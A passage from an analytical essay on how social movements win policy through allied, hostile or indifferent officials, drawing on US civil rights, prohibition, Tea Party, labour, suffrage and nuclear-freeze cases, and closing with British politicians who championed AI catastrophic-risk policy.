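The conditions rank the first four bills correctly but do worse on the last two, because 1966 scores at least as well as 1968 in every row. Yet the housing law passed in 1968, after Democrats had lost 47 House seats in the 1966 elections and the movement had become weaker and more divided. The law's weak enforcement could make it a modest gain that needed fewer conditions, which would help explain why it passed in 1968 but not why the Senate rejected a similar bill in 1966.

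The bills' content and whom they affected explain part of the difference between 1965 and 1966. The 1964 and 1965 Acts mainly imposed changes on white southerners, so a senator from Ohio or Iowa could vote for them without asking much of his own voters. A housing law would apply to white homeowners and landlords in every state. In Luders's terms, the officials the movement needed now faced higher costs for conceding.

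The protest also worked differently in Chicago. In Alabama, state and county officials were among those who beat marchers, and Johnson could overrule them on constitutional grounds. In Chicago the attackers were residents, and the police often protected the marchers. The mayor, Richard Daley, was one of Johnson's most important Democratic allies. The campaign ended in late August with an agreement between the movement, the city and the property industry that had no means of enforcement. McAdam's explanation applies where white violence forces the federal government to act against local officials, which did not happen in Chicago.

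Party scores also do not reflect the change in position of Dirksen, the pivotal official. He had called the 1966 housing provisions unconstitutional, and his opposition made it hard to find enough Republican votes for cloture. In early 1968 he supported a compromise. His reasons are uncertain. The riots of 1967 may have persuaded him that Congress had to act, and newly elected Republican senators who favoured the bill made it politically harder for him to oppose it within his own party. The Senate voted before King's murder, but the murder may have helped the bill pass the House.

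A friendly government was therefore important but not enough. Before 1964, southern Democrats and the filibuster made strong laws nearly impossible, regardless of protest. After the 1964 election, a strong voting rights bill was within reach, and the Selma protests hastened it. Protest best explains when the administration acted and how boldly, especially in 1963. Protest and allies cannot explain the defeat of the 1966 bill on their own, because the burden it placed on northern voters and the opposition of one Republican leader also mattered.

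### Riots and white voters

Public attention had also shifted by 1966. A riot broke out in the Watts area of Los Angeles five days after Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act, and others followed in the next few summers. In the polls Wasow used, the share of Americans who named crime, riots or similar issues as the most important problem reached about 41% in August 1967. He studied whether protest changed how white people voted, and whether the effect differed when protesters were violent.

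He first followed the same counties through the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. He counted a county as exposed if a protest with at least ten participants (or ten arrests, in one of his data sets) had taken place within 100 miles in the previous two years. In counties that were at least 90% white, nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democrats' share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while nearby violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. He used Democratic votes as a rough measure of support for black interests, since most black voters had come to support the Democrats.

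Cities that had riots may have been turning against the Democrats anyway, so Wasow used rainfall to estimate the riots' effect on the vote. After King's assassination, 137 violent protests broke out in April 1968, and people are less likely to go out on the streets in heavy rain. If rain in the week after the assassination affected the November vote only by preventing riots, comparing wetter and drier counties gives the effect of the riots. By this method, violent protest reduced the Democratic vote by between 5.6 and 7.9 points in mostly white counties. Rain just before the assassination, and rain later in April when few riots occurred, had no significant effect on the vote, as the method requires.

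The estimates based on rainfall are three to four times as large as those from ordinary comparisons of the same riots, which were about 1.6 to 1.8 points. The true effect could be large, or the rainfall estimates may reflect something other than the riots. Neighbouring counties share weather, so the comparison depends more on a few rain systems than on hundreds of separate counties. Rain would also have kept people away from peaceful memorials, many of which newspapers probably missed.

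Wasow then simulated the 1968 election as if those 137 protests had not happened, using a cautious estimate of 1.96 points. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who had led the 1964 Act through the Senate, won in about 75% of the simulations. The simulation assumes that every vote Humphrey regained would have come from Richard Nixon. Some might have come from George Wallace, the segregationist third-party candidate, and each of those would have narrowed Nixon's lead by only half as much.

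Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands, however, found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot increased voter turnout and support for some measures to fund education. In an article by Blei, Enos warns against applying the findings on the 1960s to other periods, because racial tension was then near its peak and the destruction was much greater than in more recent riots. Some research on the 1960s also found that riots led to higher welfare spending under certain conditions, as Piven and Cloward would expect.

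The housing law is consistent with both sides' arguments. It passed after the worst riots of the decade, so white reaction to violence did not prevent new civil rights legislation. But Congress added an anti-riot measure to it, and voters then elected a president who had campaigned on law and order. Wasow measured presidential votes, so his results cannot establish why particular senators voted as they did in 1966 or 1968, but they suggest that officials who feared a white backlash judged their voters correctly.

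### Getting the money after the vote

Passing a law left much undecided in the rural South, where local white officials usually ran the programmes it funded. Johnson's War on Poverty, which began in 1964, sent federal money to local Community Action Programs, which poor people were supposed to help run. The president and the federal agency were friendly, but most local officials were not.

In *Social Movements and Policy Implementation*, Andrews studied how this worked in Mississippi from 1965 to 1971. White leaders set up the first programmes without civil rights activists to keep control. Where the movement was well organised, activists later won seats on decision-making bodies, and their counties received more Community Action money. Officials in Washington wanted poor black southerners to take part, but their support had more effect where an organised movement could claim the seats.

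A wider comparison gives more weight to disruption. In *Social Movement Targeting and Policy Outcomes*, Banerjee, Young and Schwartz examined antipoverty spending in all 736 counties of eight southern states between 1965 and 1968. The programme was most fully implemented where black protest had been strongest, and disrupting white-owned businesses was an effective way to get funds. Electoral considerations and officials' efforts to direct money where it was needed mattered little without pressure from a movement. If that result is right, the movement and the friendly federal government depended equally on each other.

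Repression did not always prevent movements from influencing policy. Brown (2008), in *Repression, mobilization, and social policy*, compared counties in Virginia and distinguished repression in particular confrontations, which earlier research had found weakened local movements, from repression through institutions. In Virginia, institutional repression could unite a movement and help it influence poverty programmes. It gave activists who disagreed about other things a common opponent, and those who had organised against it were ready to act when federal money arrived.

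## Whether movements can create the officials they need

The Virginia activists were ready when federal money arrived, but they had not put the officials who sent it in office. Most researchers who test the mediation model likewise treat officials as a condition that a movement faces. Some scholars object that a strong movement changes who holds office and what those officials want. If they are right, it is bad advice to tell a movement to wait for a favourable context, because the movement can help create one.

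Tests that treat allies as given would also understate what movements achieve. In the earlier invented example, a campaign raised the lead-pipe bill's chance of passing from 1% to 3% under an unsupportive government and from 10% to 40% under a supportive one. If the bill's supporters have a 20% chance of winning the next election, the bill's overall chance is 2.8% without a campaign and 10.4% with a campaign that doesn't affect the election, a gain of 7.6 points. If the campaign also raises the supporters' chance of winning to 50%, the bill's chance becomes 21.5%, a gain of 18.7 points. A researcher who compared campaigns only under the same kind of government would miss more than half of that gain.

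Amenta and colleagues accept that governments and movements shape each other. But they note that American movements have seldom got their own people elected, and have more often seen them appointed to agencies and commissions. The disagreement is therefore about how often movements create allies, by what means and how quickly.

### Frightening incumbents

The Anti-Saloon League, which campaigned to ban alcohol, relied mainly on threats to sitting officials. It was founded in 1893 and, according to the National WWI Museum and Memorial, worked county by county and state by state. The National Endowment for the Humanities' *Going Dry* reports that the League never ran its own candidates. It backed anyone who would vote for prohibition, whatever their party and however much they drank, and campaigned against anyone who would not. It targeted seventy Ohio legislators, all of whom lost their seats,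 and then helped defeat the state's governor, Myron Herrick, in 1905.

Many state legislators of that period served only a term or two, so some of the seventy would have left anyway. Herrick's defeat is better evidence because his fellow Republican Andrew Harris was elected lieutenant governor on the same ballot. A general swing against the party can't explain that difference, although Herrick had other critics besides the League.

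The threat worked because the League's supporters would vote on one issue and switch parties to do it. A few thousand such voters can decide a close race, as with the tenants in Senator Cole's constituency. The League also asked little of legislators, who could vote dry without giving up drinking or leaving their party.

By the 1916 elections, the Anti-Saloon League and its allies had helped elect the two-thirds majorities in both chambers of Congress needed to propose a constitutional amendment, according to Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League*. The United States didn't enter the First World War until April 1917, so Ohio State University's *World War I* calls it a myth that the war caused Prohibition. The war did give campaigners patriotic arguments, which probably helped ratification.

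The League had help building its support. According to the Newberry Library, groups such as the Woman's Christian Temperance Union had been teaching Americans about the dangers of drink for more than a generation. A sceptic like Burstein could argue that legislators were following public opinion, but the League made it politically risky for them to ignore that opinion, and could do so even in districts where most voters cared more about something else.

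Officials who vote with a movement out of fear may still disagree with it. The Newberry Library cites a senator's joke that Americans "voted dry and drank wet". Congress and the states repealed Prohibition in 1933, once voters had turned against it and the Anti-Saloon League could no longer punish politicians who openly opposed it.

### Electing supporters

The Tea Party, a conservative movement that grew out of anger at the federal response to the 2008 financial crisis, concentrated on replacing officials. On 15 April 2009, the day tax returns were due, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies. Large rallies probably took place where voters were already turning against President Obama, so a simple comparison of rally size and later votes would be weak evidence that the rallies changed votes.

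*Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rainfall to get around this problem, as Wasow later did for the 1968 riots. It compared 588 counties where at least a tenth of an inch of rain fell that day with 2,170 drier ones, adjusting for how likely rain was in each. The two groups had voted similarly before. Rain cut attendance by about half.

In a county of 100,000 people, their estimates imply that dry weather led to about 82 more protesters in 2009 and about 1,040 more Republican votes in the House elections of November 2010, or between 12 and 13 votes for each extra protester. The rallies seem to have gained these votes by building an organisation. Dry counties had about 13% more local organisers in 2010, and their rallies that April were roughly twice as large. In a survey shortly before the election, people in dry districts were about 6 percentage points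 more likely to support the movement strongly.

Sitting members of Congress also voted more conservatively if they came from dry districts, where rain had not reduced turnout at the rallies. The American Conservative Union, a lobby group, scores members from 0 to 100 on how conservatively they vote. In 2010 those from dry districts scored three to four points higher, which amounts to about one extra conservative vote out of 24. Lohmann's idea is that politicians respond to protest because they learn something about voters from it. If rain determined the size of a rally, its size was no guide to local opinion, and members should have discounted it as better information arrived. Their response did not fade between 2009 and 2010, which conflicts with Lohmann's idea.

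The researchers also found that Democrats from dry districts were 9.4 percentage points more likely to retire, but this is weak evidence because only about 12 of the 256 Democrats in their data retired.

There are reasons to be cautious about the rest. Mellon, in *Rain, rain, go away*, lists 194 other ways weather might affect the outcomes researchers study, any of which could bias a comparison like this one. For example, sunshine may have made the rallies more enjoyable as well as larger. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) points out that standard tests can also find effects that don't exist, because neighbouring places share both weather and political trends.

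Madestam and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis with rainfall on 627 other April days, which could not have affected the rallies. About 9% of those days gave a larger effect on the Republican vote share, in either direction, than the real date, so the result does not quite meet the usual 5% standard. When they combined all their outcomes, the share fell to 2.9%, so the rallies probably had some effect, though its size is uncertain. Their estimate that the rallies produced 3.2 to 5.8 million Republican votes nationally implies about seven votes per protester rather than twelve.

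The rallies changed who held office less than these totals suggest. The Republican share of the vote was about 1.9 points higher in dry districts, enough to change the winner only where the Democrat would otherwise have won by less than about four points. Republicans took the House in 2010, but Democrats kept the Senate and the presidency. The movement had gained allies who could block legislation but could not repeal Obama's health care law.

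### Becoming a pillar of a party

A movement that joins a party's coalition may no longer have to win over the party's officials one at a time. The political scientist Daniel Schlozman compared five such attempts in his book *When Movements Anchor Parties*, which he summarised in an interview in Writer Interviews (2015). The table combines his results with a judgement of what each movement could offer.

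| Movement | Party | What it could offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised labour, from the 1930s | Democrats | Votes, money and campaign workers | Long alliance |
| Christian Right, from the late 1970s | Republicans | Churchgoers' votes and church networks | Long alliance |
| Abolitionists | Republicans | Committed activists and voters | Entered the party but could not stay as Reconstruction collapsed |
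| Populists, 1880s and 1890s | Democrats | Farmers' votes in the South and West | Movement collapsed |
| Antiwar movement, 1960s | Democrats | Activists, but few votes it could promise | Movement collapsed |

In The Nation's *How to Take Over a Political Party*, Schlozman describes how a movement offers a party votes, from its own supporters or through the networks and money it controls, in return for the party advancing the movement's agenda. The offer is worth most when the party can't get the same thing elsewhere. Outside the cities where they had strong organisations, the Democrats had few ways to mobilise new industrial workers without the unions. The Christian Right could offer the Republicans voters who were not yet firmly theirs. Many evangelicals had backed the Democrat Jimmy Carter, and Public Seminar attributes their break with him partly to the threat to tax exemptions for Christian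 schools that parents used to avoid desegregation.

The Populists' votes were not enough to win the curbs they wanted on banks, railways and large corporations. Their demands threatened powerful people inside the Democratic Party, particularly in the South. In 1896 the Democrats adopted the Populists' most popular demand, to expand the money supply by coining silver, and nominated William Jennings Bryan. The Populists also endorsed him and had little left to bargain with. Labour leaders, by contrast, wanted higher wages and secure unions, which northern Democrats could support without breaking up their coalition.

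The antiwar movement lacked leaders who could strike a bargain. Many activists distrusted electoral politics, and a Democratic president was running the war they opposed, so nobody could credibly promise their votes to a candidate. Some activists later held senior positions in the Democratic Party for decades, but Schlozman thinks they did little to restrain American foreign policy. Officials who come from a movement can still be unable to deliver what it wanted.

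### What unions got from Truman

The labour alliance delivered only part of what unions asked for. *Political Mediation and American Old-Age Security Exceptionalism* (McCarthy 2014) uses 7,401 documents from unions and business associations to study pensions between 1940 and 1965. In 1943 the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation of industrial unions, set up a political committee that sent tens of thousands of people to campaign for Democratic candidates. CIO leaders wanted both larger Social Security benefits and pensions from employers.

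Unions won employer pensions with help from President Truman's officials. In 1948 the National Labor Relations Board, whose members the president appoints, ruled that companies had to bargain with unions over pensions. Steel companies resisted, and in September 1949 a board that Truman had appointed recommended that they pay for pensions. Unions gained better fringe benefits in 47% of the 399 contracts renegotiated earlier that year and in 96% of the 88 renegotiated over the rest of the year. Private pension plans covered 3.8 million employees in 1940 and 21.6 million in 1960.

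The unions mostly failed on Social Security, which required Congress to act. A CIO-backed bill to expand benefits never got out of committee. Republicans and southern Democrats opposed it, and most northern Democrats declined to back it because they thought it had no chance. Even the large increase of 1950, in McCarthy's account, mainly made up for inflation. Truman could direct federal agencies to help the unions, but on legislation he was one of many pivotal officials.

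This result matters under the collective-benefit standard because the unions' electoral work mainly benefited their own members. The pensions spread to some other companies, but retired people in general gained much less.

McCarthy checked whether Truman simply liked unions by looking at how he treated one that had not campaigned for him. The American Federation of Labor (AFL), which did not officially endorse Democrats at the time, was organising farm workers in California. During a long strike that began in 1947, Truman undercut the strikers by extending and enlarging a programme that brought in Mexican workers. McCarthy concludes that the CIO's votes explain why Truman treated the two federations differently.

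Federal labour law excluded farm workers, so the board that helped the steelworkers had no power to help them, which weakens the comparison. The mineworkers' case also fits McCarthy's argument poorly. They won a pioneering pension in 1946, after Truman seized the mines to end their strike, and McCarthy treats this as part of the CIO's push. But they had left the CIO in 1942, and their leader, John L. Lewis, had endorsed the Republican candidate for president in 1940. Truman seems to have given in because they could stop the country's coal supply, which is closer to Piven and Cloward's explanation.

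### Changing who votes

In 1964, about 7% of eligible black adults in Mississippi were registered to vote, too few to threaten officials or replace them. By 1967, after the movement's registration drives and the Voting Rights Act, about 60% were registered. That year voters elected Robert Clark, the first black member of the state legislature since the nineteenth century.

Kenneth Andrews compared Mississippi's counties from the 1960s to the early 1980s. Where the movement had built strong local organisations, more black people registered to vote and more black candidates ran for office, and the difference lasted long after the protests ended. Andrews attributes this to the leaders, contacts and experience that the local groups left behind, which candidates could use. The movement could not have done this alone, because federal registrars and courts had to overcome local officials.

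White politicians also adapted. In 1966 the legislature let counties elect their supervisors by countywide vote, in which white majorities could outvote black neighbourhoods. It also made some elected posts appointed. Clark was still the only black legislator in 1975.

Amenta and colleagues warn against treating every official from a movement's constituency as a product of the movement. A black sheriff elected in 1979 might never have marched or shared the activists' aims. Even so, the right to vote also changed white candidates' incentives, since in many counties they now needed black votes to win.

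### Who moved first

A movement can seem to have put its allies in office when it only endorsed candidates who were likely to win anyway, as the Townsend Plan may have done. The best check is to compare the endorsed candidate with others who faced the same voters and the same national swing, as with Herrick and Harris.

Parties may also act before movements do. In 1933, two years before the CIO existed, Roosevelt signed a law guaranteeing workers' right to organise, and he strengthened that right in 1935. He thereby helped create the movement that became his ally, and the CIO's leaders built their first electoral organisation for his 1936 campaign. Similarly, the conservative strategist Paul Weyrich encouraged the preacher Jerry Falwell to found the Moral Majority, the Christian Right's best-known organisation, in 1979.

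Records of who took which position, and when, can settle some of these cases. For example, the party platforms that Schickler compared suggest that northern Democrats turned towards civil rights well before the protests of the 1960s. He gives unions part of the credit, so the union movement may have helped create the allies that the civil rights movement later found.

The clearest evidence comes from accidents that strengthen a movement in some places and not in others, because local politicians can't have caused them. The rainfall study is valuable for this reason, despite its faults. But it compares counties, so it would miss any national reaction to the Tea Party that affected wet and dry places alike. It also can't show whether a movement could win over a party, since there is only one Republican Party to study. To answer that question, researchers have to rely on a few historical cases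 and the order of events within them.

Researchers can distinguish converting officials from replacing them by following individual legislators. If the same people vote differently after a campaign, it has changed their behaviour. If only newcomers vote differently, the movement has at most changed who won. The Tea Party seems to have changed both how sitting legislators voted and who won elections.

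### One election or several decades

A movement can replace officials, or frighten those who remain, within a single election cycle. Republicans won the House nineteen months after the Tea Party's first national rallies, but the movement benefited from a favourable year, many vulnerable opponents and a party ready to accept its voters. The Anti-Saloon League needed twelve years to defeat a governor and twenty-three to secure a dry Congress, partly because it was seeking a constitutional amendment.

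Joining a party usually takes longer. Public Seminar describes how supporters of Barry Goldwater, the conservative Republican who lost the 1964 presidential election badly, worked their way through the party until Ronald Reagan won the presidency sixteen years later. Opponents of abortion began organising nationally after the Supreme Court legalised it in 1973, and the Court did not overturn that ruling until 2022. Organised labour moved faster, but it had millions of new members and a president who already wanted their votes.

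Changing the electorate took decades in Mississippi, even after Congress passed a strong law. A movement that needs a new policy within two or three years therefore has little choice but to threaten incumbents or help their challengers, mostly in close seats. If few seats are close, or its supporters won't vote on the issue, it will have to work with the officials already there.

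## What movements can do when officials are hostile or indifferent

Most movements can't replace officials quickly, so they may spend years facing officials who don't want to help. The mediation model calls all such officials unsupportive, but their reasons for not helping affect what a movement can do.

Indifferent officials have nothing against a measure but see no gain in it, like Senator Cole before the lead-pipe bill becomes popular. The model implies that assertive action should work fairly well on them, because they lose little by giving in. Hostile officials have a reason to stop the measure, such as a promise to landlords. A movement's threat has to outweigh the support they would lose among their own backers by giving in, so the model predicts few gains until the government changes. A group without democratic rights is in an even worse position, because its members can't vote anyone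 out.

Indifference can be hard to tell from hostility. A committee chair who keeps postponing a hearing may be busy, or may be trying to block the bill. One test is to ask the chair for something that involves almost no effort or political risk, since an indifferent official will often agree. Even then, an indifferent official may become hostile once opponents organise.

### Taking the campaign elsewhere

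A movement blocked in one place can look for friendlier officials or more useful voters in another. American suffragists tried this before the Nineteenth Amendment gave women the vote nationally in 1920. The political scientist Jo Freeman describes how Alice Paul held the party in power responsible for the lack of a suffrage amendment, a tactic she had learned in Britain. In 1914 Paul's organisation urged women in states where they could already vote to oppose every Democrat, including members of Congress who supported suffrage. She set up the National Woman's Party in 1916 for the same purpose, but in the election that year President Wilson, a Democrat, won ten of the twelve states where women could vote for president.

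Paul's campaign asked women who already had the vote to put other women's suffrage ahead of everything else, and too few did. It also punished politicians who supported suffrage. Winning the vote in more states seems to have worked better. New York gave women the vote in November 1917, so the largest delegation in Congress now had to face women voters. Wilson endorsed the amendment two months later, though the war and the militants' picketing of the White House may also have influenced him.

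Movements don't always win more easily in places where they can organise more easily. Amenta and colleagues cite a study by Marie Cornwall and her co-authors that found the suffrage movement had no effect in the states where it mobilised.

A movement can also ask sympathetic groups abroad to press their own governments. Black South Africans, who could not vote in national elections, called for foreign boycotts from the 1950s. In October 1986 the US Congress imposed economic sanctions on South Africa, overriding President Reagan's veto by 313 to 83 in the House and 78 to 21 in the Senate. American campaigners, unlike black South Africans, could threaten to vote their legislators out of office. South Africa held its first election open to all adults in 1994.

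The foreign route took decades, and sanctions also hurt black workers. Scholars disagree about how much sanctions contributed compared with unrest inside the country and the end of the Cold War. The approach fails if no foreign government has both leverage and voters who care. The target can also dismiss the pressure as outside interference.

### Asking for less

Smaller gains seem to need fewer conditions, and one way to get them past a hostile executive is to attach them to a bill that must pass. In 1992 Congress added a nine-month halt to nuclear tests, with strict limits on later ones, to a bill funding energy and water projects. President George H. W. Bush objected to the clause but signed the bill on 2 October. The bill also funded a huge particle accelerator in Texas, his home state, and he faced an election a month later. The United States conducted no nuclear test explosions in the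 next three decades.

Peace groups had campaigned for a test ban since the 1950s, but it helped that the Cold War was over and that Russia and France had already stopped testing. A clause in a spending bill is also easy to lose, because congressional leaders can remove it when they merge the House and Senate versions, and many such clauses lapse after a year.

Officials can grant a report or a commission to avoid granting anything else, but a commission can also bring activists together. President Kennedy set up a Commission on the Status of Women in 1961, partly to deflect demands for the Equal Rights Amendment, and its report declined to endorse the amendment. The states then created their own commissions. At a national meeting of these bodies in 1966, frustrated delegates founded the National Organization for Women, which went on to campaign for the amendment.

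A movement that recruited its members with a large demand can find it difficult to ask for less later. Amenta and colleagues report that the Townsend Plan later sponsored bills with more modest pensions. Opponents kept quoting its original demand for $200 a month to turn the public against these bills.

### Defending existing rules

Veto points can protect a movement when a hostile government wants to change the law. In 1981 the Reagan administration and its industry allies backed a bill to weaken the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. Environmental groups fought the bill, and Henry Waxman, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, delayed it until it stalled in 1982. The threat also helped recruitment, and the Sierra Club, one of the largest environmental groups, nearly doubled its membership between 1980 and 1983.

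The groups saved the Clean Air Act, but they couldn't make the government enforce it. The Reagan administration cut the Environmental Protection Agency's budget and staff, which it could do without changing the act. Anne Gorsuch, the agency's head, resigned in March 1983 after a dispute with Congress over documents about toxic waste. Defending the act also took effort that might have gone into new laws. Congress did not pass controls on acid rain until 1990, after Reagan had left office.

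### Surviving until an opening

Some movements have to last for decades before officials will listen. In 1989 the sociologist Verta Taylor described the American women's movement between 1945 and the 1960s as "in abeyance". A few committed activists kept it going although the press and most politicians were unsympathetic. According to the writer Marc Hudson's summary of her argument, such a group can pass on networks, goals, tactics and a shared identity to a later wave of activists.

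Taylor's main example was the National Woman's Party, which worked from Washington after 1920 to win the Equal Rights Amendment. Freeman notes that it relied more on legacies and wealthy benefactors than on a large membership, so it could survive without popular support. Its members were mostly white, well off and increasingly old, and they put the amendment ahead of almost everything else. These traits helped the party last but made it bad at recruiting. The amendment first reached Congress in 1923, and Congress approved it 49 years later.

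The political scientist John Kingdon explained why such groups should have proposals ready. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed officials and others who worked on American health and transport policy. He argued that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely separately. When they come together, a "policy window" opens, and people who have been promoting a solution can attach it to a problem that worries officials. Some windows open predictably, such as when a law expires or a new administration takes office. Others follow a disaster or scandal. Most close quickly, so a group that starts drafting after one opens will often be too late.

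In February 1964, while the House was debating the Civil Rights Act, Howard Smith of Virginia moved to add sex to the forms of job discrimination that the bill would ban. The National Woman's Party had the proposal ready and had lobbied him to make it. Smith was a segregationist who opposed the bill, but he had long supported the Equal Rights Amendment, and historians still dispute whether he hoped to defeat the bill or wanted the change. The House accepted his proposal by 168 to 133, and it became law with the rest of the Act.

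The civil rights movement, not the party, had created this opportunity, and the party benefited from it by working with one of that movement's opponents. The party's contribution is hard to isolate because women in Congress, especially Martha Griffiths of Michigan, also fought for the change.

Like political openings, policy windows are easy to identify after a law has passed. Kingdon's theory is still useful advice for organisers, because drafting a proposal in advance takes little effort. But a prepared group can wait decades in vain, and its draft may no longer suit the problem if a window does open.

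### Adjusting after each defeat

According to CSCHS Review's *Women Jurors* (2020), some states extended jury service to women automatically when they gained the vote, but in most, including California, women had to win it separately. In 1920, three-quarters of states still barred women from juries or in effect kept them off. Legislators in those states ranged from indifferent to openly opposed.

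Holly McCammon and her co-authors argued in *Becoming Full Citizens* (2008) that some of these campaigns won much sooner than others because of "strategic adaptation". McCammon developed the argument in a later book, using public records and the archives of women's organisations to write a history of the campaign in each of 15 states. She looked for activists who noticed a signal, such as a lost vote or an opponent's argument, reconsidered their tactics in response, and then changed them.

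When legislators claimed that women did not want to serve on juries, adaptive campaigns organised surveys and letters to prove them wrong. When appeals to equal citizenship didn't persuade some women, campaigners argued that mothers would bring useful experience to cases involving children. Adaptive campaigns also tended to reintroduce a failed bill instead of moving on to an easier goal. In states that were slow to change the law, activists gave up for long periods or repeated the same methods.

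McCammon used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) to find which combinations of features were associated with winning sooner than average. The average campaign took about 22 years. Campaigns in Wisconsin, California and Vermont took less than ten, while those in Colorado, Georgia and Texas took more than thirty. Several combinations led to adaptation, with features that included diverse membership, internal disagreements that forced leaders to examine their tactics, people who belonged to more than one of the allied groups, and links to women legislators.

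The gap of at least 20 years between the fastest and slowest states can't show how much adaptation achieved, because Georgia and Texas limited voting in other ways and had little competition between parties, so their officials had less to fear from any campaign. Researchers also have to interpret a campaign's records to judge whether it adapted, and they may see more signs of learning if they know it won quickly. A campaign that kept trying would have had more chances to win even if it never changed its methods. The best evidence for adaptation comes from within the slow states, where McCammon found that campaigns eventually succeeded after the same features appeared. This comparison holds the state constant, though legislators may also have become friendlier over those decades.

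Adaptation also seems easier against indifferent officials than hostile ones. When legislators say that women don't want to serve, campaigners can respond with evidence that many do. Such evidence is less likely to move a legislator whose real objection is to women's equality.

### The nuclear freeze under Reagan

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze had huge public support, but President Reagan opposed it. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Reagan took office in January 1981 and began a large military build-up, and his officials spoke publicly about fighting a nuclear war.

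On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people marched to Central Park in New York, in one of the largest demonstrations in American history. That year nine of the ten states that held referendums on a nuclear freeze approved it. Polls found about 70% support, though support fell sharply when the question suggested that the Soviet Union might cheat or gain an advantage. State referendums could show Congress what voters thought but could not bind the federal government, which alone decides on nuclear weapons.

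In August 1982 the House rejected a nuclear freeze resolution, 204 to 202, in favour of an alternative that Reagan supported. In May 1983 it passed one, 278 to 149. Democrats had gained 26 seats between the votes, but that explains only part of the change. Members had also weakened the text, so that the freeze would lapse if arms reductions did not follow within a reasonable time. Less than three weeks later the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze in October, 58 to 40.

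Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, supported the nuclear freeze and lost 49 states. Many people who favoured the freeze evidently did not base their vote on it. Under the mediation model, the movement was large and had its issue on the agenda, but it posed no credible threat to the president's re-election.

Several scholars nevertheless think that the freeze movement influenced arms control. The historian Lawrence Wittner quotes Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, recalling that the White House saw the movement as a threat to congressional support for its weapons programme and to Reagan's re-election. Reagan showed little interest in talks on reducing long-range weapons during his first year, but he proposed them in May 1982. The Central Park rally came later, so it can't have caused the offer. But more than 150 Vermont town meetings had endorsed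 the freeze that March, and senators had introduced a resolution a few days later. Reagan also softened his language, saying from April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

Sceptics point out that the weapons programme mostly went ahead. The United States began deploying new missiles in Europe in November 1983, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks on them. The two countries signed a treaty banning such missiles in December 1987, when the movement had shrunk and Mikhail Gorbachev was leading the Soviet Union. Its terms resembled an offer Reagan had made in 1981, before the freeze became a mass campaign but after large protests in Europe. Reagan had also disliked nuclear weapons long before he was president.

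The movement probably affected when Reagan began negotiating and how he talked about nuclear war, but the evidence that it changed the terms of any treaty is weak. McFarlane's recollection is useful because he had no obvious reason to flatter the movement, but he gave it years later. Even if he was right, the administration may have opened talks mainly to protect its weapons programme, in which case the movement's success in getting onto the agenda made passage less likely. The freeze campaign survived by merging with an older peace group in 1987, and the new organisation was among the groups that pressed for the 1992 halt to nuclear testing.

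### Whether to escalate

Activists who face unsympathetic officials often argue that they should escalate because they have nothing to lose. The mediation model partly supports this argument, as do the sit-ins of 1960, which won concessions from unsympathetic shop owners.

Research on the Vietnam War gives mixed support for escalating against a government. Doug McAdam and Yang Su found in 2002 that protests involving violence or property damage were associated with more pro-peace voting in Congress, but also with fewer votes on the war overall. Large peaceful demonstrations were associated with more frequent votes, which were less likely to favour peace. According to Amenta and colleagues, McAdam and Su concluded that the movement had little influence because it could not threaten elites and persuade the public at the same time.

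Others argue for restraint because escalation can turn indifferent officials into opponents. In May 1911 the British House of Commons voted 255 to 88 for a bill to give some women the vote, but the government did not allow time for it to become law. Militant suffragettes smashed shop windows across central London in March 1912, and later that month a similar bill lost by 222 to 208. Some members blamed the militants. But many Irish members had also turned against the bill, partly because they feared it would endanger the government that had promised Ireland home rule. The bill lost by only 14 votes, so either cause could have been enough to defeat it.

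Experiments published by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff in 2020 found that people supported a movement less after reading about extreme tactics such as blocking highways or vandalism, even if they already leaned towards the cause. The experiments measured the immediate reactions of people who weren't officials, so they can't show whether the loss of support lasts or changes policy. Wasow's research on riots in the 1960s suggests that losing support can at least change votes.

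Escalating under a hostile government can reduce a movement's chance of getting a friendly one at the next election. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the tenants' union gives the lead-pipe bill a 3% chance under an unsupportive government and a 40% chance under a supportive one. Escalating doubles the bill's chance this term to 6%, a gain of 3 points. But suppose it also cuts the chance of electing a supportive government from 50% to 40%. The bill is 37 points more likely to pass under a supportive government, so its chance next term falls by a tenth of that, or 3.7 points, which is more than the union gained this term.

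The evidence for escalating is strongest where the tactic harms the target directly and outsiders have little influence over its decision, as when a shop is boycotted. Restraint seems wiser where indifferent legislators follow voters who dislike the tactic. The model also counts electoral threats as assertive, but they give bystanders much less reason to object than a blocked road does.

People without the vote can't vote officials out, so they often have to rely on protest and on the sympathy of those who can vote, as the marchers in Birmingham and Selma did. A group can suffer the harms of confrontation and gain nothing if its protests leave bystanders unmoved or if nobody reports the repression it faces.

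## Officials who have championed AI catastrophic-risk policy, 2023–2026

AI catastrophic risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, loss of human control or harm of similar scale. Campaigners who want governments to reduce it need officials who will act, and at the start of 2023 they had very few. Legislators have since passed many laws on discrimination by algorithms, faked images and children's use of chatbots, but these don't count as catastrophic-risk policy. Some bills combine catastrophic risk with jobs or data centres, so legislators may vote for them for reasons unrelated to the risk.

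### Britain and the European Union

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, was the first head of government to champion policy on catastrophic AI risk. In November 2023 he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". He also set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

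Sunak was a champion and also a pivotal official, because his party had a majority and could probably have passed a law. He chose not to propose one, arguing that a government could not write sensible laws about something it did not yet understand. Companies promised to let governments test their models but were not required to. Labour replaced his government in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by autumn 2026.

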